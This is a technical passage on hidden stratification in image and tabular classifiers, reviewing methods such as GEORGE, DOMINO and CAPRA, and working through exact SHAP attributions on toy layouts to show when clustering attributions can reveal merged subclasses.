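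### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named hidden stratification, and their best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They examined a network trained on CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest x-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain.

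The table gives AUC and positive predictive value. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Positive predictive value is the share of the network's positive predictions that are correct.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
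| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflects performance on patients whom doctors were already treating. The network was much worse at finding untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal. It had apparently learned to rely on the drain, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis.

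The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If all three had been calculated with the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906. The comparison sets or the mix of cases must therefore have differed somewhat, but this hardly explains the 0.17 gap between the subclasses.

The hip-fracture results in the same paper fit the formula better. The measure is sensitivity, the share of real fractures that a network detected, which is its accuracy within the "fracture" class. Overall sensitivity was 0.981. For the four fracture locations, it was 0.997 (319 cases), 0.987 (169), 0.957 (29) and 0.911 (81), and the average weighted by these counts is again 0.981. Cervical fractures had the lowest sensitivity. They make up about 14% of these 598 cases but roughly 7 of the 11 or so that the network missed.

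A classifier can perform better on a rare subclass than on a common one. In the MURA x-rays, metal hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal images, and the classifier's AUC for it was 0.98, against 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43%, but the AUC for it was 0.76. Hardware is easy to see, whereas degenerative disease is subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list low prevalence, inaccurate labels, subtle features and misleading correlations as likely causes of poor performance on a subclass.

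They also tried to find the subclasses automatically by running k-means on the network's representations of each class and comparing clusters with high and low error rates. This worked for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It missed two known subclasses in MURA, hardware and degenerative disease, whose shares differed between the clusters by only 3 and 4 percentage points.

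### How far an accuracy gap can separate subclasses

Sohoni and colleagues developed this idea into a method called GEORGE, which looks for subclasses the classifier handles poorly and then retrains it to do better on them. They distinguish two causes of hidden stratification. One is inherent hardness, where a subclass resembles another class so closely that no available classifier could do well on it. The other is imbalance. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can mean doing much worse on a rare subclass to do slightly better on a common one. They construct a family of datasets in which ordinary training's accuracy on the rare subclasses falls towards zero as those subclasses become rarer, while training with the true subclass labels keeps it close to 100%. Subclass labels can correct errors caused by imbalance, but those caused by inherent hardness require a more flexible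 model or more informative features.

Their reason for expecting to find the subclasses without labels is that an accuracy gap already separates them to some extent. Take two equally large subclasses of one class, with accuracies x and y, where x is larger. If we divide the class into the examples the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then

share of the correct group that comes from the first subclass = x / (x + y)

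share of the incorrect group that comes from the second subclass = (1 − y) / (2 − x − y)

If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 on one subclass and 0.6 on the other, and each subclass has 1,000 examples, the correctly classified group contains 900 examples of the first subclass and 600 of the second, so it is 60% pure. The misclassified group contains 100 of the first and 400 of the second, so it is 80% pure. If the accuracies were 1 and 0, the two groups would match the subclasses exactly.

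Dividing the class into correctly and incorrectly classified examples is less informative when one subclass is rare. In the earlier example with 95% and 5%, the incorrect group contains 19 examples of A and 20 of B. B is heavily overrepresented there, since it makes up only 5% of the class, but almost half of the group is still from A. The correct group also contains 30 of the 50 examples of B.

If the accuracies are equal, both formulas give 50%, so the division gives no information about the subclasses. A gap in accuracy implies that the subclasses are at least partly separable, but subclasses with equal accuracies may or may not be. The merged CIFAR-10 pairs, for example, formed separate clusters despite having no accuracy gap.

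GEORGE first trains an ordinary network on the merged labels, compresses its last-layer representations to fewer dimensions, and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering tended to miss small groups, which often had the most errors, so GEORGE makes too many clusters and then discards the spurious ones. Finally, it trains a new network to minimise the average loss on whichever cluster performs worst. Because GEORGE clusters representations rather than just separating correct from incorrect predictions, it could find subclasses with equal accuracy if the network happens to represent them differently, but the accuracy argument gives no reason to expect this.

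The experiments show how well the clusters stand in for the real subclasses. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, 95% of them shown against the matching background. CelebA contains faces labelled blond or not blond, and only 6% of the blond faces are men. ISIC contains benign and malignant skin lesions. The figures are accuracies for Waterbirds and CelebA and AUCs for ISIC.

| Dataset | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst known subclass | Worst known subclass after GEORGE |
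|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| ISIC | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.876 |

The clusters clearly showed a problem in all three cases but made it look smaller than it was. Retraining helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but did almost nothing on ISIC. Sohoni and colleagues also report a gain of 22 points on Waterbirds, where accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 60.7% to 83.3%. That result used a different validation set, in which the rare subclasses were more common than in the training data.

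The researchers' best example of a discovery still came from ISIC. Many of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, the clustering also divided the benign images without a patch into two kinds that the researchers had not specified. At least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that doctors had also found difficult and had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters.

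On CelebA, the cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. When the researchers clustered representations from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large set of other images, the share rose to 93%, and retraining with those clusters brought accuracy on the worst subclass to 87.3%. The network trained on hair colour had evidently not separated the blond men well. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason for this kind of failure. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that doesn't matter for the label, so clustering its representations can miss groups defined by that variation. On the other datasets, however, the original representations worked better than BiT's.

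### Searching for groups with low accuracy

Later methods define what they look for partly by the accuracy gap. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as finding meaningful groups of examples on which a trained model does worse than on the rest. Its method, DOMINO, represents each image with a separate network trained to match images with text. It then clusters the examples by this representation, the model's prediction and the correct label, so that examples in the same cluster tend to look alike and share the same kind of error.

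The DOMINO paper tests its method on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak group. The groups were rare, had unusually noisy labels, or lacked a feature that normally accompanies the label, such as the chest drain in x-rays of pneumothorax. DOMINO found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest, although the model performed worse on the weak group in every case. Subclasses on which the model does equally well are not weak groups, so the task excludes them.

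Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a simplified version of DOMINO to chest x-rays and skin lesions. They left out the correct labels so that the method could also run on unlabelled images from a working hospital. They added two artificial marks to the x-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. Each mark appeared more often on images with the disease, which encouraged the classifier to rely on it. Comparing accuracy on x-rays with and without the vertical lines missed most of the resulting accuracy gap between subgroups, whereas the groups the method discovered captured the accuracies of all four combinations of marks, even though it had no information about the marks.

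On the unaltered x-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with under 60% accuracy, while most groups had around 90%. One group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions had an accuracy of 5%, so the classifier must have labeled at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant.

In October 2026, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues from the same team published a larger analysis of the x-rays, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used 223,228 images, 22,281 of them for testing, and a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They compared 15 discovered groups with 17 groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race and the direction of the x-ray beam.

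| | Discovered groups | Groups from records |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Range of sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from the rest | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |

The discovered groups have the wider range, partly because of how the method forms them. The group with the lowest accuracy, called A5, had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity (the share of images without the condition that the classifier correctly called negative) of 0.02, so the classifier called almost every image in it positive. Because the clustering uses the classifier's predictions, it can group confident positive answers together even if the patients have nothing else in common. Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded characteristic that explained A5. A5 is a useful warning about the classifier's confident answers, but it is weak evidence of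 a distinct kind of patient.

The accuracy of a single group can also be misleading. In another group, A14, accuracy was 0.91, higher than the 0.87 for the whole test set, but sensitivity was 0.15. Each group contains images from both classes, and its accuracy is a weighted average over them. Most patients in A14 did not have an enlarged heart, so the classifier could miss about 85% of those who did and still have high accuracy.

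Some of the groups had a recognisable cause, such as A10, where many images showed pacemakers. Retraining the classifier to do better on A10 raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%, although only 200 of the test images had pacemaker annotations. Other differences remained unexplained. For example, A4 and A14 had similar recorded characteristics but differed by 24 points in sensitivity. The groups also depended on the outside network that supplied the image representations. Four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease when this was a biomedical network, but none were with the general-purpose network, even though the performance gaps were similar. Different groupings of the same patients can therefore produce large gaps, and the size of a gap does not show which grouping is medically meaningful.

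*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that starts from characteristics people can already name, such as age, sex and image quality. CAPRA trains models to estimate these properties from the image itself, corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of images with recorded values, and then checks performance along each property. It is meant for hospitals that lack the records needed for an ordinary subgroup check.

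Adding CAPRA's groups to five existing training methods on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest x-rays improved accuracy on the worst group in 14 of the 15 comparisons and balanced accuracy in 11. In the remaining comparison, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for a strong existing method on chest x-rays. CAPRA's groups also agreed with the property most closely tied to failure for 83.3% of the retinal images, compared with 37.4% for ExMap, which clusters explanation heat maps. On chest x-rays, ExMap agreed more often, at 84.2% against 70.5%. The comparison favours CAPRA because its models learn to predict the same properties that define a correct group. For the same reason, CAPRA can only find weaknesses related to properties that someone has included, so it would probably miss a subclass that nobody has named.

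### Equal accuracy, different features

None of these searches is designed to find a model that does equally well on two subclasses for different reasons. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) notes that average performance can be equal across groups even when the model's scores and the true outcomes are distributed differently in each. For example, a classifier could be 90% accurate on two groups but make only false alarms in one and only misses in the other. Sensitivity and specificity would reveal that difference, but not a difference in the features the model uses to reach correct answers, because such measures compare only the model's outputs with the labels.

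Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search directly for the group in which a given feature's average attribution differs most from its average over the whole dataset. They tried this on a random forest trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. Using SHAP, they found a group in which the number of prior offences mattered much more than overall. The group made up about 9% of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and African American men.

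The forest's accuracy on this group was only about 1% lower than on the whole population, and its false positive rate only about 1% higher, so an accuracy check would probably have missed the group. But a separate model trained for the group raised accuracy there by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%, so there was much more room for improvement than the small gap suggested.

The group includes both people who were arrested again and people who were not, so it isn't a hidden subclass of a single label. The search also needed recorded columns for race and sex. The group's average attribution may be higher only because its members have more prior offences, while the forest treats a given number of offences the same way for everyone. Chang and colleagues warn that a disparity in attributions does not guarantee a disparity in fairness. Their result does show that attributions can reveal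 a group that is barely visible in accuracy.

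## What a Shapley attribution keeps and loses of a hidden subclass

An attribution vector explains one output of a model. For a merged class, that output is usually the score for "merged", so the attributions describe how an example differs from the "other" class. They separate subclass A from subclass B only if A and B differ from "other" in different ways. Layouts 1, 2 and 3 are small enough that we can calculate every attribution exactly and see when this happens.

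### The Shapley formula

A Shapley attribution compares the model's output with and without a feature, so it needs a value for the output when only some features are known. Call this value v(S), where S is the set of known features. With M features in total, the attribution for feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first, as Sarpong and Commey explain, is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if all the features arrive in random order. With two features, the formula reduces to

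φ1 = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

where v(∅) is the value with no features known and v(1) is the value with only x1 known. This is the same averaging over two orders that gave fever and cough 30 points each.

Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only attribution rule with all four properties listed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). Efficiency means the attributions add up to the output for the example minus the output with no features known. Symmetry means two features get equal attributions if adding either one to any combination of the other features has the same effect. The dummy property means a feature that never changes the output gets zero attribution. Linearity means that if one function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

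The Shapley formula works with any definition of v(S). To compute v(S), SHAP usually fills in the unknown features from each background example in turn, runs the model on the mixtures, and averages the outputs. A different background therefore changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, not just the precision of the estimate, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes.

### TreeSHAP

The number of sets S doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation on an arbitrary model at about 20 features. TreeSHAP avoids this limit for tree ensembles by using the structure of the trees.

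In the version that Lundberg and colleagues describe, v(S) comes from following an example down a tree. If the feature at a split is known, the example takes its usual branch. If the feature is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. Take the Layout 2 tree that splits on x1 first, and an example in cell (1,0). To find v(2), the algorithm follows both branches at the first split, each with weight ½. The x1 = 1 branch ends in a leaf with score 1. The other branch splits on x2, which is known to be 0, and ends in a leaf with score 0. So v(2) is ½. In the same way, v(∅) = ¾, v(1) = 1 and v(1,2) = 1, which gives

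φ1 = ½ (1 − ¾) + ½ (1 − ½) = 3/8

φ2 = ½ (½ − ¾) + ½ (1 − 1) = −1/8

Doing this separately for every set would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP goes through each tree once, tracking the proportion of all sets that would reach each leaf. It counts sets of different sizes separately because the Shapley weights depend on size. Trees can be handled one at a time because Shapley values are linear and an ensemble's score is a sum or average of its trees' scores. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this reduces the running time from O(T × L × 2^M) to O(T × L × D²). Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

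*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that the two versions of TreeSHAP treat missing features differently. The path-dependent version uses the training counts stored in the trees, as above. The interventional version fills in missing features from a user-supplied background dataset, and the documentation for SHAP's tree program suggests 100 to 1,000 random examples. According to XGBoost's *Prediction* page, XGBoost now calculates exact TreeSHAP attributions with a newer algorithm, QuadratureTreeSHAP.

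### Merged attributions are sums

No example belongs to both A and B, so the probability of the merged class is

P(merged | x) = P(A | x) + P(B | x)

Suppose that one model outputs the left side and another outputs the two terms on the right. Replacing the unknown features with background values and averaging preserves the sum, so v(S) for "merged" equals v(S) for A plus v(S) for B, for every set S. By linearity,

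φi(merged) = φi(A) + φi(B)

for every feature i. Each merged attribution is the sum of the attributions that the example would get from the A-score and the B-score. With 10 features, an example has 20 subclass attributions and only 10 merged ones. If a feature raises the probability of A and lowers that of B by the same amount, its two attributions cancel, even though it may be the best feature for telling A from B.

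The sum rule holds under three conditions. First, the scores must be probabilities. Second, all three sets of attributions must use the same background and treat missing features the same way. Third, the merged model's output must equal the sum of the two subclass outputs. This is automatic if the merged model is just a model trained on the narrow labels with its subclass probabilities added together. A model trained separately on merged labels may not learn all the same features as the narrow-label model, as the experiments with narrower labels showed.

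Small departures from the third condition change the attributions only slightly. If the merged model's output differs from the sum by an error e(x), then by linearity its attributions differ from those of the sum by the attributions of e(x). If the error is at most 0.02 in either direction at every input, including the mixtures that SHAP creates, it can change v(S) by at most 0.02 in either direction. Each attribution is an average of differences between two such values, so it can change by at most 0.04.

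### Attributions in the three layouts

The values below are for models that give every cell its correct probability, with a background in which the four cells are equally common. Each pair lists the attribution for x1, then x2.

| Layout | Cell | Subclass | From the A-score | From the B-score | From the merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | A | (3/8, 3/8) | (1/8, −3/8) | (1/2, 0) |
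| 1 | (1,0) | B | (1/8, −3/8) | (3/8, 3/8) | (1/2, 0) |
| 2 | (1,0) | A | (1/2, 0) | (−1/8, −1/8) | (3/8, −1/8) |
| 2 | (1,1) | A | (1/2, 0) | (−3/8, 1/8) | (1/8, 1/8) |
| 2 | (0,1) | B | (−1/2, 0) | (3/8, 3/8) | (−1/8, 3/8) |
| 3 | (1,0) | A | (3/8, 3/8) | (−1/8, −1/8) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| 3 | (0,1) | B | (−1/8, −1/8) | (3/8, 3/8) | (1/4, 1/4) |

In Layout 1, the A-score and the B-score both depend on x2, but in opposite directions. At (1,1), x2 contributes 3/8 to the A-score and −3/8 to the B-score, so its merged attribution is 0. The dummy property also implies this, because the merged score depends only on x1. Every merged example has the same attribution vector, (1/2, 0), so no clustering algorithm can separate the examples by their attributions.

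Layout 2 has two subclasses but three attribution patterns. In cells (1,0) and (0,1), one feature accounts for the label and the other counts slightly against it. In cell (1,1), either feature alone would be enough for the label, so each gets a small share of the credit. The attribution vector for (1,1) lies exactly halfway between the other two. A clustering algorithm set to find three clusters would split A in half. If it were set to find two, it would have to assign (1,1) to one side arbitrarily, as it would with forest proximities. The attributions show that examples get the merged label for different reasons, but those reasons don't exactly match the subclasses.

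In Layout 3, A and B have the same attribution vector even though the model must use both features to recognise A or B. Learning either feature alone leaves the expected score at ½, so symmetry requires equal attributions. Efficiency requires them to add up to 1 − ½, so each feature gets ¼ in both cells. An error-free tree always puts A and B in different leaves here, so the attributions lose a distinction that the model makes.

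Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, tested this pattern by training XGBoost on 10,000 examples of two features combined by XOR. The model classified a validation set perfectly. SHAP gave both features an overall importance of 3.19. XGBoost's built-in gain-based measure gave one feature about 1 and the other about 0, because the first split in an XOR tree gains nothing and the second provides all the gain. Fryer and colleagues count the equal SHAP values in the method's favour, since both features matter equally, but values that credit features fairly can still hide distinct groups of examples.

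### Interaction values

SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced along with TreeSHAP, separate what a feature contributes alone from what it contributes jointly with another. With two features, the interaction value is

½ [v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)]

Each feature gets this amount for the interaction, and the rest of its attribution is its main effect.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example of what ordinary attributions miss. For the function x1 + 2·x2·x3, with independent features that average 0, each feature gets an attribution of 1 when all three equal 1, although changing x2 or x3 would have twice the effect of changing x1. Interaction values would show that x1 acts alone and that x2 and x3 act together.

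Interaction values don't help with Layout 3. In both merged cells, the interaction value is ½ (1 − ½ − ½ + ½) = ¼, and both main effects are 0. The interaction values correctly show that the model uses the features only in combination, but they are the same for A and B, so adding them to the attribution vectors would not separate the subclasses.

### The effect of log-odds

Many classifiers calculate log-odds before they calculate a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. According to its documentation, SHAP's tree program explains XGBoost's two-class models in log-odds by default, whereas random forests in the Python library scikit-learn output a probability for each class. Users can get attributions on the probability scale for XGBoost, but only with the interventional version.

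The sum rule fails in log-odds. Suppose an example has probability 0.4 for subclass A and 0.4 for subclass B, so 0.8 for the merged class. The log-odds are −0.405 for A, −0.405 for B and +1.386 for the merged class. The subclass values add up to −0.81, which has the wrong sign. The attributions can't add up either, because their totals depend on these scores.

This failure does not bring back the splits that disappeared in Layouts 1 and 3. In Layout 1, the merged score doesn't depend on x2 on any scale. In all three layouts, an accurate model outputs only two values for the merged class, one for merged cells and one for other cells. Changing the scale replaces these values with two others, which multiplies every attribution by the same factor, so equal vectors stay equal. For example, if the outputs are log-odds of +3 and −3 instead of 1 and 0, all the vectors in the last column of the table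 become six times as long.

Scale matters when the model has more than two output values. Suppose a model for Layout 2 has log-odds of −2 + 4·x1 + 4·x2. It classifies every cell correctly but is more confident about (1,1) than about the other merged cells.

| Cell | Subclass | Log-odds | Probability | Attributions in log-odds | Attributions in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | A | 2 | 0.881 | (2, −2) | (0.30, −0.14) |
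| (1,1) | A | 6 | 0.998 | (2, 2) | (0.14, 0.14) |
| (0,1) | B | 2 | 0.881 | (−2, 2) | (−0.14, 0.30) |

On the log-odds scale, x1 has an attribution of 2 for every example in A and −2 for every example in B. On the probability scale, its attribution is 0.30 in one half of A and 0.14 in the other, because the second feature can add little to a probability already at 0.881. The attribution vector for (1,1) also moves closer to the midpoint between the other two. The same model can therefore give clearer groups on one scale than on the other.

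*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives this difference in general. When log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, each feature's attribution in log-odds depends only on its own value, but its attribution in probability depends on the values of all the features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the two scales can also rank features differently. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example with two redundant warning signs in a medical triage note. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Someone clustering on the probability scale could easily overlook a feature with such a small effect.

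Clustering attributions is less useful when each attribution depends on a single feature. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves that for a two-class weighted naive Bayes classifier, with a suitable reference distribution, each Shapley vector equals the vector of per-feature log-odds contributions plus a fixed shift. The shift doesn't change the distances between points, so clustering either set of vectors gives the same groups. For a model like this, clustering attributions amounts to clustering the features after rescaling each one separately. The labels influence the groups through the rescaling, but the attributions contain no new combinations of features.

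### Changing the background

In Layout 3, A and B look the same because the background contains two kinds of "other" example. With the interventional version, the attribution vector for a whole background is the average of the vectors for each background example alone. These are the vectors for Layout 3:

| Background example | Vector for A, cell (1,0) | Vector for B, cell (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), other | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
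| (1,1), other | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1,0), merged | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0,1), merged | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average of all four | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

With (0,0) as the only reference point, an example in A gets the merged label because x1 is 1, and an example in B gets it because x2 is 1. Their attribution vectors are (1,0) and (0,1), which clearly separate the subclasses. With (1,1) as the reference, A gets the label because x2 is 0, and B because x1 is 0. This also separates the subclasses, but the two vectors are swapped, so averaging the attributions over both references removes the difference.

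The cancellation is complete only if (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common in the background. If their shares are p and r, the vector is (p, r) for A and (r, p) for B. With shares of 35% and 15%, for example, A gets (0.35, 0.15) and B gets (0.15, 0.35). Real data are rarely perfectly balanced, so a faint split may remain with a standard background. How clearly it shows depends on the mix of "other" examples as well as on how different A and B are.

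In Layout 1, A and B get the same vector whatever the reference point, so a single reference doesn't reveal every split. Choosing the point is also difficult. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that attributions from a fixed baseline are highly sensitive to the choice of point, and that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x1·x2, which is also the A-score in Layout 1. For the example (1,1), the reference (0,0) gives (1/2, 1/2) and the reference (1,0) gives (0,1). Both attributions are correct, but each explains the output relative to a different reference.

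A less arbitrary background consists of nearby points that the model classifies differently from the example. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant called Counterfactual SHAP that uses such points. In Layout 2, (0,0) is the only cell with a different label, so every merged example is compared with it. The vectors are (1,0), (0,1) and, for cell (1,1), (1/2, 1/2), so there are again three patterns. In Layout 3, both (0,0) and (1,1) are one change away from each merged cell. Using both gives (1/2, 1/2) for A and for B, so the split disappears again unless the procedure uses only one of the two points.

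Researchers disagree about how much the background matters in practice. *RelShap* (2026) argues that using the training data or the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference if the two have similar distributions, and that distortions come from skewed or manipulated backgrounds. This argument is about how stable the attributions are. In Layout 3, a larger or more representative sample of the same data would only bring the two vectors closer to (1/4, 1/4).

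Changing the background data can also affect attributions for examples far from the change. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares SHAP attributions for the same point in two datasets that differ only in a group the point does not belong to. Both features had positive attributions in the first dataset, but x2's was negative in the second. The same thing happened when the known formula behind the data replaced the trained network, so training alone did not cause the change. LIME's attributions for the point were more consistent. A cluster of merged examples could therefore move because of a change elsewhere in the background.

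### When features are correlated

When features are correlated, SHAP can reveal a split that the model ignores, depending on how it fills in missing features. Suppose we change Layout 1 so that x1 and x2 agree in 90% of examples, with both values of each feature still equally common. The merged score is still x1. If SHAP fills in missing features from the whole background, A and B get the same vector, (1/2, 0).

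The missing features can instead be filled in only from examples that match the known features. Knowing that x2 = 1 then raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, while knowing that x2 = 0 lowers it to 0.1. The Shapley formula gives (0.3, 0.2) for A and (0.7, −0.2) for B, so the two vectors are far apart even though x2 has no effect on the model. For B, x2 gets a negative attribution because x2 = 0 usually goes with a low score, and x1 gets a larger positive one to offset it.

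A and B do differ in x2, so the split is real, but it comes from the correlation in the data. It might be useful to someone who only wants to find groups, but it would be misleading as evidence of what the classifier learned from the merged label. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would not show the split if the tree uses only x1, because its counts come from the tree's own splits, none of which involve x2.

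### Using the scores of other classes

Giving the two kinds of "other" example their own labels also recovers the split in Layout 3. The model then has one output each for the merged class, class (0,0) and class (1,1). The attribution for the merged score is still (1/4, 1/4) for both subclasses, but the attributions for the other two scores differ between them.

| Score | Vector for A, cell (1,0) | Vector for B, cell (0,1) |
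|---|---|---|
| Merged | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Class (1,1) | (1/8, −3/8) | (−3/8, 1/8) |
| Class (0,0) | (−3/8, 1/8) | (1/8, −3/8) |

An example in A is not in class (1,1) because its x2 is 0, and an example in B is not in that class because its x1 is 0. The last two rows sum to (−1/4, −1/4) in both columns. By the sum rule, this is the vector for a single "other" class that contains both kinds of negative example. Merging the negative examples was therefore enough to hide the split between the positive ones.

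With only two labels, the probabilities of "merged" and "other" always sum to 1, so the attributions for one are the negatives of those for the other. SHAP returns both sets for a two-class random forest in scikit-learn, but combining them adds no information.

*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* found two subgroups within one class of simulated data with almost this structure. The researchers drew 1,500 points with ten features, two of which largely determined the class. Class 1 contained mostly points where both were positive, class 2 mostly points where both were negative, and class 3 mostly points where they had opposite signs. The subgroups were the two halves of class 3. The researchers clustered the attributions for all three class scores together, so each example had 30 numbers instead of 10. The table suggests that the attributions for the class 1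 and class 2 scores accounted for most of the separation between the subgroups. If the researchers had merged those two classes as well, the same data could have looked much less divided.

Attributions for the scores of other classes can even separate A from B in Layout 1. If (0,1) and (0,0) have separate labels, the score for class (0,1) gives A the vector (−3/8, 1/8) and B the vector (−1/8, −1/8). Yet the model gives A and B the same three probabilities, and a tree can keep them in one leaf. The vectors differ because SHAP also runs the model on mixtures in which x1 is 0, where x2 does affect the output. Attributions can therefore separate two subclasses even when the model treats the actual examples the same way.

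### LIME and gradient methods on Layout 3

LIME's coefficients depend on how its linear model represents the altered copies. One option is to record whether each feature was kept or changed. For an example in A, the original has the merged label, changing one feature makes it "other", and changing both makes it merged again. The same is true for B, so LIME fits the same linear model to both. If the four possible copies are equally common and the weight of a copy halves with each changed feature, each feature's coefficient is 1/3.

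The other option is to use the raw values of x1 and x2 as inputs. The fitted surface is the same, but the coefficients now show the effect of increasing a feature, and are (1/3, −1/3) for A and (−1/3, 1/3) for B. These coefficients reveal the split, which the other description hides even though it uses the same copies and weights.

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature, so they need a model with a smooth output, such as a neural network. One smooth function that matches Layout 3 at all four cells is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Its gradient, the list of its slopes in each feature, is (1, −1) for A and (−1, 1) for B, which clearly separates the two. The gradient is computed at each point without averaging over a background, so this difference can't be averaged out. However, the four cells don't determine how a network behaves between them, so another network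 with equally good predictions could have different gradients. For a tree ensemble, the gradient is zero almost everywhere because the output changes only in jumps.

Integrated gradients again uses a reference point. It averages each feature's slope along a straight line from the reference to the example, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. With (0,0) as the reference, it gives (1,0) for A and (0,1) for B, the same as the single-reference Shapley attributions. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many references from the data. When the four cells have equal shares, it gives (1/4, 1/4) for both A and B, so averaging removes the difference between them here too.

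If the model's output depends only on x1, none of these methods separates A from B in Layout 1 with the original two labels. The slope for x2 is zero everywhere, and changing x2 in a copy does not change the output.

### When a split can show

In all of these cases, apart from splits that correlated features can create, attributions show a split only where the subclasses differ from the rest in different ways and the background does not average this out. In Layout 1, both subclasses differ from "other" in the same way, by having x1 = 1. In Layout 2, they differ in different ways and the difference survives, although one cell has both. In Layout 3, they also differ in different ways, but an evenly mixed background cancels the difference. "The rest" depends on the score being explained, so labelling the other examples more finely can reveal a split inside the merged class.

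A merged class whose attribution vectors form a single cluster may therefore still contain subclasses. The model may not use the difference between them, as in Layout 1, or it may depend on that difference for every correct answer, as in Layout 3. Attributions for the merged score form one cluster in both cases. Repeating the calculation with background examples from one part of the "other" class at a time would separate the subclasses in Layout 3 but not in Layout 1.

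## Experiments that merge known classes and try to recover them

Layouts 1, 2 and 3 contain no noise, and their classifiers make no mistakes. To test attribution clustering under less tidy conditions, researchers take a dataset with detailed labels, merge some of the labels, train a classifier on the result, and check whether clustering the classifier's attributions recovers the original classes. The results range from almost perfect recovery to failure, and seem to depend largely on which classes the researchers merged.

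### The procedure

1. Give two or more classes the same label, set the original labels aside, and train a classifier on the merged labels.
2. Compute an attribution vector for every example.
3. Select the examples of one merged class.
4. Reduce their vectors to a few dimensions (some studies skip this).
5. Cluster the vectors.
6. Compare the clusters with the original labels.

Most of these steps involve a choice that can change the result. In step 2, a classifier with k classes produces k scores, so an example with p features has p attributions if only the merged class's score is explained, or p × k if all the scores are. In step 3, selecting examples by their predicted class leaves out every example that the classifier got wrong. If the classifier is only 60% accurate on a rare subclass, 40% of that subclass is left out of the clustering.

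Step 4 is useful because slight noise in thousands of near-zero attributions can add up and outweigh a large difference in the few features that matter. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Other options are t-SNE and the newer UMAP, which have similar aims and both tend to exaggerate gaps.

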